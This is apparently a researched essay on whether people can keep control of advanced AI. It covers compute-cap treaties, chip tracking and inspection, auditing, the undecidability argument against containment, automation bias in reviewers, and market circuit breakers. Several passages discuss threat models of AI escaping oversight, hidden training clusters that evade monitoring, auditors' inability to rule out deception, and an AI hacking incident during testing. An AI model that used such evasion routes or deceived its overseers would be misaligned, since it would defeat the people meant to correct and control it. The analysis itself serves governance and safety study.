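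Grace also compares AI with corporations, which can do far more than any one person and pursue goals that differ from the public's. Corporations cause problems, but people have mostly kept them in check. Grace acknowledges that this may be because corporations are made of people. An accountant can refuse to falsify the books, or call a journalist. A company staffed by AI would have fewer people who might do that.

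These arguments are strongest against the idea that one brilliant system could quickly take over, and weaker if there are millions of copies. The 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's speculative estimate would be 70 times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. People might also give AI bank accounts and signing authority because it is convenient, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control. Grace thinks it is reasonable to worry about AI, but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

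### What the figures show

If institutions hold AI back, its effects on software should shrink between the writing of code and its use by customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this pattern, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With AI, coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

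Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how large the other obstacles would have to be. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else. If releases rose by 30%, coding must have taken about 36% of the time needed to release a program, and even instant coding would have raised releases by only 56%. The estimate is rough because AI may also write more code than a program needs.

The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view on the speed of economic change. It is weaker evidence about control, since a team could release 30% more software while understanding less of what is in it.

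Results on the Remote Labor Index support their critics. The benchmark, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

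Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that AI companies test what is easy to score, such as bar exams, and that the results reveal little about real work. That objection is much weaker here, because clients paid for these projects. But the index starts after someone has written the brief and collected the files, and it doesn't measure how many clients would hire an AI. When an agent fails on 59% of projects, somebody also has to tell the good work from the bad. So the index is strong evidence that AI is catching up with skilled freelancers, but it does little to show that AI is replacing the people who hire them.

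### How the 2025 predictions have held up

The prediction of slow economic change has done well so far. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about this but not about the dangers. Thompson found average economic growth in the United States, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But their prediction covers decades, and a critic objects in *AI is not normal technology* that slow early effects don't make AI a normal technology. The statistics could look the same until shortly before AI transformed the economy.

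They also made two predictions that are easier to test. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. This still holds, narrowly. On a scale where the average person scores 0, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the best AI forecaster about 30 and professional superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events, about 35. AI has beaten people at a different task, predicting which new business ventures would succeed, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

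Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction was that AI would be no better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so this result doesn't contradict their exact prediction. But they based the prediction on the claim that human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible, and that claim now looks wrong.

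They have changed their emphasis most on recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near it, but admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were setting up a research organisation, partly to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, they gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

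Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mostly because of AI's help. That is much faster than the guide would suggest. Lambert (2026) takes a middle position in *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

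The hacking that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 also weakens the idea that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. It happened during testing, so customers could not have prevented it by being careful.

### A few fast sectors

Suppose that AI makes 90% of the important decisions in a few sectors that add up to 2% of the economy, and 2% of them everywhere else. The average across the economy is below 4%, but if those few sectors include AI research, computer security and weapons, what happens in them could decide what happens to everyone else. This is the main difficulty for the normal-technology view. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

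Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI before causing harm. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, because much of it is secret and the subject needs deeper analysis.

One argument is that fast sectors usually depend on slow ones. If an AI company designed a drug in an afternoon, it would still need volunteers for the trials, a factory and doctors willing to prescribe it. This protects people from a company with a long lead in research as long as its products need other people's cooperation, but software that can break into a power station over the internet doesn't need it.

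For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences spread across society. Banks and power companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, though governments have been reluctant to invest in this kind of resilience. For AI research, Narayanan would have regulators target "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with no people involved, because that is where people could lose control.

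So slow adoption protects people in most of the economy without anyone planning it, but in the fast sectors people stay in charge only if they act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of successful regulation is the introduction of new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators could act after the crash because prices had largely recovered within the hour. With AI that builds its own successors, they would probably have to set limits before anything went wrong.

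## The case that governments and companies can set the course

People who think that governments and companies can still set the course of AI rely mainly on the fact that chips are easier to control than software. Anyone with a copy of a program can send it abroad in seconds or run it on another machine. But frontier AI also needs huge numbers of scarce chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that hold them are expensive, and their weight and heat make them hard to move or hide. A rule about chips could therefore bind the few companies that build the most capable models, without anyone having to watch every programmer.

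This directly answers the claim that nothing can stop AI from replacing human control, although it doesn't show that anyone will make such a rule. Companies could also hold themselves back, as Amodei proposes, but two of the most detailed plans rely on governments.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the supply chain as narrow enough to monitor. It has roughly these steps:

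1. A company designs the chip. Nvidia designs the vast majority, though Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own.
2. A factory prints the design onto silicon. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these. In 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips.
3. Two or three companies make the fast memory that sits beside the processor.
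4. Other plants join the processor and memory in one package, test it and build it into servers.
5. The owner installs thousands of chips in a data centre with heavy power lines and cooling.

Inspectors could count the chips at the factories, before they are widely distributed. TSMC still dominates this stage. It holds 72.5% of the whole market for making chips to order, including those for phones and cars (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in three months, but much of that growth came from parts for PCs, memory and supporting chips, so it is weak evidence that China can soon do without TSMC.

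A bottleneck also strengthens the company that controls it. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. A government that wanted to regulate AI through TSMC would need cooperation from both the company and Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, mainly on chips it designed itself, so a rule that covered only Nvidia's chips would miss most of the largest owner's computing power. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that much of the five companies' capacity was not being used by the top frontier developers and could be rented by others.

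AI chips are usually compared in units of the H100, an Nvidia model from 2022. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Losing track of 1% would leave the equivalent of 150,000 H100s unaccounted for, and Epoch AI can't fully identify who owns a significant minority of the total.

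### Aguirre's plan: tools without replacements

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, objects to one kind of AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines it by a combination of three qualities:

- Autonomy: it can carry out long tasks without much human supervision.
- Generality: it can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for.
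- Intelligence: it matches human experts.

A self-driving car has autonomy, GPT-4 has generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has intelligence. People combine all three, so a machine that did the same could replace them outright. Aguirre would stop companies from building such machines unless they could guarantee control over them, but would let companies keep selling all other AI as tools. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, but compares them to a chainsaw and the machines he would restrict to a pet tiger. He also accepts that scientists with good tools would take longer to cure diseases than a superhuman AI might.

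His rules get stricter the more of the three qualities an AI has. If it is strong in two, its developer would have to register it before training and pass independent safety audits before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need a kill switch that nobody could remove.

By these definitions, some agents on sale in late 2026 probably already have all three qualities. In March 2025 the plan would mostly have blocked future products, but now it would also block existing ones, and the companies that sell them have much more to lose.

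Limits on computation serve as a backstop. Developers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Aguirre would ban any AI that had taken more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train and run, or that ran faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips working together. Those chips would need about 116 days to reach the 10²⁷ limit. No AI had used that much computation when Aguirre wrote, but a company with the equivalent of a million H100s to spare could reach the limit in about 12 days.

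The total would include the training of any larger AI whose answers the developer used to train the model. A developer therefore couldn't make a small model look harmless by leaving out the larger one.

Aguirre would also change who pays for harm. Under ordinary fault-based rules, victims have to show that a company was careless, which is difficult when nobody can explain why an AI acted as it did. He would make companies pay for any harm done by an AI with all three qualities, even if they had not been careless, as the law already does with keepers of wild animals. Liability would also be joint, so if an agent emptied a shop's bank account, the shop could claim the whole sum from either the developer or the company running the agent, and those two would settle how to split the cost. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal penalties in the worst cases.

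A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its AI was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. This gives companies a reason to build tools even before a regulator writes detailed rules. But a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little more reason to fear a larger one. Aguirre agrees that liability isn't the right way to prevent harm on the largest scale, and relies on licences and the computation limits instead.

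The United States would begin alone by ordering a pause on training above the limit, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. It could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the institute turned from technical research towards policy after mid-2023. Others had already drafted a moratorium treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The MIRI draft is much stricter than Aguirre's plan. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

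| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Reporting starts at | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, with approval needed |
| Closer checks on clusters of | About 1,000 H100s | More than 16 H100s |
| Research | Bans on a few kinds of system, such as self-replicating AI | Bans on work that makes general AI more capable or efficient |

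Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation as the MIRI limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. People could still use the models they already have.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a site open to inspectors, or declare the site where it already stood. It would also have to provide a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, since somebody might repair them. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve, on site and in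 writing, any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Countries that joined could keep buying and using AI chips, which gives them a reason to sign. A country that broke the rules, or stayed outside and worked towards superintelligence, would normally face sanctions and visa bans first. If these failed, members could sabotage its projects, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not have made that promise. If that country had nuclear weapons, an attack could start a far worse disaster than a broken training limit.

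The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of 15 countries, which could order an inspection by majority vote. Neither country could then block an inspection alone, but the two leading AI powers may be less willing to sign. Under the veto, a refusal would at least be a warning to the other country, and both could still monitor each other with spies and satellites.

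Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks, but in 2025 they thought neither government was worried enough to sign. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million could agree with them about chips and inspections and still reject the agreement.

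### Finding the chips

Both plans require someone to know where the chips are. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures and a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips.

| H100s in one cluster | Power for the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably easy |
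| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | Increasingly difficult |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

The clusters that are hardest to find would also take the longest to exceed the training limit. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as one public charging point for an electric car, so satellites will not detect them, but their owner would need two years to complete a prohibited training run.

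Governments could find the largest data centres with methods they already have. Satellite images show substations and waste heat, chipmakers keep sales records, and the technicians who install cooling know where they have worked. Aluminium smelters use as much electricity as large data centres, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check for hidden chips. Some rough estimates are already public, though a treaty would need actual counts. Epoch AI had estimated who owns the world's AI chips, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use.

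Secret projects are the main worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government that gathered 100,000 of them in one place could pass the limit in an afternoon. But it would need a large staff and as much power as a small city. Any of the staff might talk, and the draft offers asylum to informants and their families. These safeguards would be much less effective against a few researchers who had found a way to build powerful AI on ordinary computers.

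### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange data very quickly, while answering users' questions requires much less. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables between the chips, which would let a company serve its customers but not train a new model. They could also rerun a sample of the company's declared work and check whether the results matched. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on such checks was still at an early stage. Where inspectors couldn't be sure, the chips would have to stay switched off.

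Chips could do some of the checking themselves. Aguirre suggests giving each chip a licence that runs out after a set amount of computation, and a list of the other chips it may connect to. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. If the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because light can travel only 600 kilometres in that time and the message has to make a round trip.

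Aguirre thinks current chips contain the hardware for a first version of these controls. Scher and colleagues doubt that such controls would withstand a determined government. They cite a 2024 estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Both may be right, since controls that stop a company from cheating may not stop an intelligence agency. Until more robust controls exist, a treaty between rivals would need on-site inspectors.

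Auditors could examine things that counting chips cannot reveal, such as how a company uses a model internally before releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches only the first, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level, which would give auditors more confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Even a sound audit can go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their systems.

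### When better methods need fewer chips

Any fixed limit on computation gets looser as developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over six years developers could do with 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit, what now takes 10²⁷, Aguirre's limit. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed to about a seventh of what it had been.

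Aguirre wants an international agency to lower the limit as methods improve, and he admits that computation might one day stop being a useful measure. Lowering the limit would eventually extend the rules to home computers. To avoid that, Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient general AI and better AI chips. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limit meaningful. They think enforcement is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, whom inspectors could interview.

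That assumes people do the research. Judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic, AI was doing a growing part of it by late 2026. An inspector can question a researcher, but would struggle to tell whether a permitted model was answering customers or working out a better way to train its successor. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models didn't obviously have this ability. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI now seems close to that point or already past it, so an agreement signed today would need more intrusive monitoring than the one they drafted.

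An agreement also can't recall models that are already public. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their training limit by mid-2025, many of them open, and they accept that people will keep using these. They set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP to prevent anyone from improving these models much. But 16 H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would pass that limit in about ten weeks. The rules would work better against the next generation of open models, because somebody has to train a model before publishing it.

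### Who would hold the off switch

Strong enforcement gives power to whoever runs it. The MIRI draft allows for equipment that would let the council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify what they were doing. With only the United States and China on the council, two governments could switch off computers that a third country's hospitals and tax offices depended on. The longer countries wait to agree to such a system, the more they will rely on AI, and the more powerful the threat of a shutdown will be.

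Aguirre admits that within one country his plan would look much like nationalising computing power. He considers that safer than a merger between a government and the companies that own the most powerful AI. Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. That argument is good if superintelligence is near and its owners can control it. If it is far off, governments would have gained new powers over researchers and computers to prevent something that wasn't imminent.

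The design of the switch can limit some of this power. Aguirre suggests that a chip's licence could require signatures from several independent parties. If any three of five countries could renew it, no country could keep a forbidden project running alone, and the United States and China, even together, could not switch off anyone's chips unless a third country also refused to sign.

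## Whether people can oversee faster and more capable systems

Countries that hold the keys for signing a chip's licence still have to know when to refuse. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that there is no reliable method for deciding this about a superintelligence. Wiener worried that people would understand fast machines too late, but if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, people could not reliably decide when to refuse even with unlimited time.

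### An argument from the limits of computing

The argument builds on a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936. No checker can correctly predict, for every computer program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would stop if the prediction was "runs for ever" and run for ever if the prediction was "stops", so the checker would be wrong either way.

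Alfonseca and colleagues extend this from stopping to harming:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program that only calculates, such as one that searches for a number with some odd property. On a computer cut off from the world, it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a second program that runs this calculation and then, if the calculation ever finishes, opens a dam above a town.
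4. The second program harms people exactly when the calculation finishes.
5. The checker's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether the calculation finishes. No checker can do that for every calculation, so the checker in step 1 can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and take in information as complex as the state of the world. It follows that no general method can determine whether it will do harm. Rice's theorem, a related result, rules out a general method for deciding any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may therefore not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

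The proof is sound, but it applies to any machine that can run any program, including an ordinary laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches a missile. People reasonably use phones anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about how such a machine would behave, which the theorem doesn't prove.

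Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the method has to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. The theorem rules out a checker that always does both, but it doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks any action it can't show to be harmless. Such a checker would block some harmless actions too. If it couldn't clear most of a superintelligence's proposed actions, people would be safe but would have little reason to build the superintelligence.

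People can also settle particular cases without a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the most that a program of a given size can write before it stops. No procedure solves this for every size. At the time of their paper, about 40 programs of one small size seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateurs determined whether each program of that size stops, using several specialised methods and a computer-checked proof.

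Engineers can make oversight easier by building systems they can check. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, as they have done for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think this is no use against a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted programs and a superintelligence has to be general. But engineers can put a restricted program around a general one. Suppose a bank's AI agent can pay out money only through fifty lines of code that refuse any payment above £500 and any daily total above £5,000. Engineers can prove that those lines enforce both limits. The bank then doesn't need to understand the agent to know the most it can lose through payments in a day. Someone still has to check whether the payments are sensible.

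### How well people review

Reviewers often approve mistakes that they would have caught on their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The second error matters a great deal for oversight because a supervisor who waits for an alarm will miss problems that don't trigger one.

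*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
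|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced doctors did better, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The AI was simulated, and a hospital would be very unlikely to keep a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A more accurate product would mislead doctors less often, but it would also give them less practice at noticing its mistakes.

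*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI recommendations that are harder to check. It also reports that the AI's explanations don't consistently help and occasionally make people trust a wrong answer more. This is a bad sign for overseeing very capable systems, whose work will often be the hardest to check.

A reviewer can also fail by making the same mistakes as the machine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients. With an AI assistant, the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared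 with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. That difference could be chance, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. But in the 38.8% of cases, the doctor made the same mistake independently and would have been useless as a check on the assistant.

Doctors may be less easily swayed by AI at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which software could not distinguish notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes written by doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text, but they could have been ignoring it. That would protect them from its mistakes, but they would also get no benefit from it.

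Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that a reviewer needs time, information, incentives and mental engagement to challenge a machine, and otherwise approves its decisions without scrutiny. An employer can provide time, information and incentives, but a clerk who approves 400 correct payments in a row has trouble staying mentally engaged, however conscientious she is.

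### When the machine is better than its reviewer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. These differences are in Hedges' g, which counts roughly in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

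When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems examined, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

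If this holds for newer systems, human review helps least where AI is most capable. A firm that measures only average accuracy would then drop the reviewer even if the reviewer cost nothing. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who wrongly changes four ordinary decisions in every hundred may still be worth having if she stops the one payment in ten thousand that would have bankrupted the firm. Experiments with a few dozen hotel reviews can't measure how often people catch such rare and serious mistakes.

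Experiments may also understate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled result. In a typical study, participants made 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only ten studies told participants the outcomes. When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on outcomes, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. The first estimate rests on few results, and the true effect could be zero. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

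The result suggests that reviewers can learn when to distrust a machine, provided they soon find out what the right answer was. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but an official who approves an AI's plan for a pension system may not find out during their career whether it worked.

AI now outperforms people by a wide margin in some skilled work. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47%. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*,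 notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the first set, and that neither took part. The comparison therefore overstates the gap between AI and a good hospital, but a generalist would often have to decide whether to trust the AI's diagnosis.

Suppose such a doctor reviews 100 of the hard cases, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The system gets 17 cases wrong, and she gets about six of those right. But she gets about 53 of the other 83 wrong, so when she and the system disagree, she is right about one time in ten. A sensible doctor would learn to defer to the system, but if she always did, she would catch none of its 17 mistakes.

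A doctor overseeing a more capable diagnostic system does better to test its diagnosis than to compare it with her own opinion. Even if she would never have thought of a rare tumour, she can order the blood test that confirms it or rules it out. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), contrasts work that is easy to check, such as formal proofs, with open-ended research, which calls for either a trusted agent or expensive supervision. So a less capable person can oversee a more capable system where an independent test exists and someone is willing to pay for it.

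### Stopping fast systems by rule

Some systems act too quickly for people to test each result. Share trading is the best-documented case, because firms automated it years ago and exchanges keep records timed to a fraction of a second.

On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Their value followed the share prices of 500 large American companies. According to the American regulators' report, the program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Buyers withdrew and prices plunged.

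At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and soon began to recover. The pause worked because it interrupted the selling and gave buyers a chance to return, which did not require anyone to understand the crash. Five seconds is long enough to notice that something is wrong but not to work out what. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and researchers still dispute parts of it.

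Many individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly traded at a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, had people available to step in when its trading system failed on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on seven of the company's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, a long-abandoned program on that server began sending orders and kept sending them after customers' purchases were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, or roughly 1,500 a second. It lost more than $460 million, over $10 million a minute, and survived only because other firms rescued it.

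Before trading began, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody recognised them as a warning. Once the losses started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers then began to send bad orders too. Staff had the authority and motive to stop the system, but they didn't understand what was wrong. The company had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could halt the orders.

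American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single company's shares if the price moves too far within minutes. People worked out these rules slowly and in advance, and machines apply them at machine speed. In the bank example described earlier, this is the role of the manager who sets the rules, not the clerk or the supervisor.

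People can still choose a limit badly. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The thresholds were so close that, after the first pause, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped again. On 7 January, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading, and were able to correct their mistake because a stock market can recover from a bad week.

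### Where the comparison with trading fails

A circuit breaker needs something to measure. A market has prices, which everyone can see and which usually move when something goes badly wrong. An AI agent that handles a company's correspondence has no equivalent. It could send 10,000 ordinary emails and one that gives away a trade secret, and counting the emails would not reveal the leak. Even in trading, price limits can miss mistakes. By 2012 American exchanges already paused trading in individual shares when prices moved sharply, but those pauses did not depend on whether Knight had intended its orders.

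Exchanges also have the advantage that every order passes through them. An agent with internet access can act through thousands of websites that belong to other people. The bank in the earlier example gets the same advantage for payments by sending them all through the same fifty lines of code, but it would have to do something similar for the agent's emails, files and purchases.

Stopping a system also has to be safe. Stock markets already close every night, so a 15-minute halt does little damage. But an air traffic control system can't just shut down while planes are flying, and in the invented country that lives on AI revenue, switching off the AI would stop everyone's allowance. The more people depend on a system, the more its limits need to include a plan for what takes over when it stops.

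People also can't always undo what happened before the limit took effect. Exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of 2010, but nearly all of Knight's trades stood. Tomašev and colleagues class trades as irreversible, along with deleting a database and sending an email, and want stricter limits on what an AI may do in such cases. For example, an agent could be allowed to draft any email but need permission to send one outside the company.

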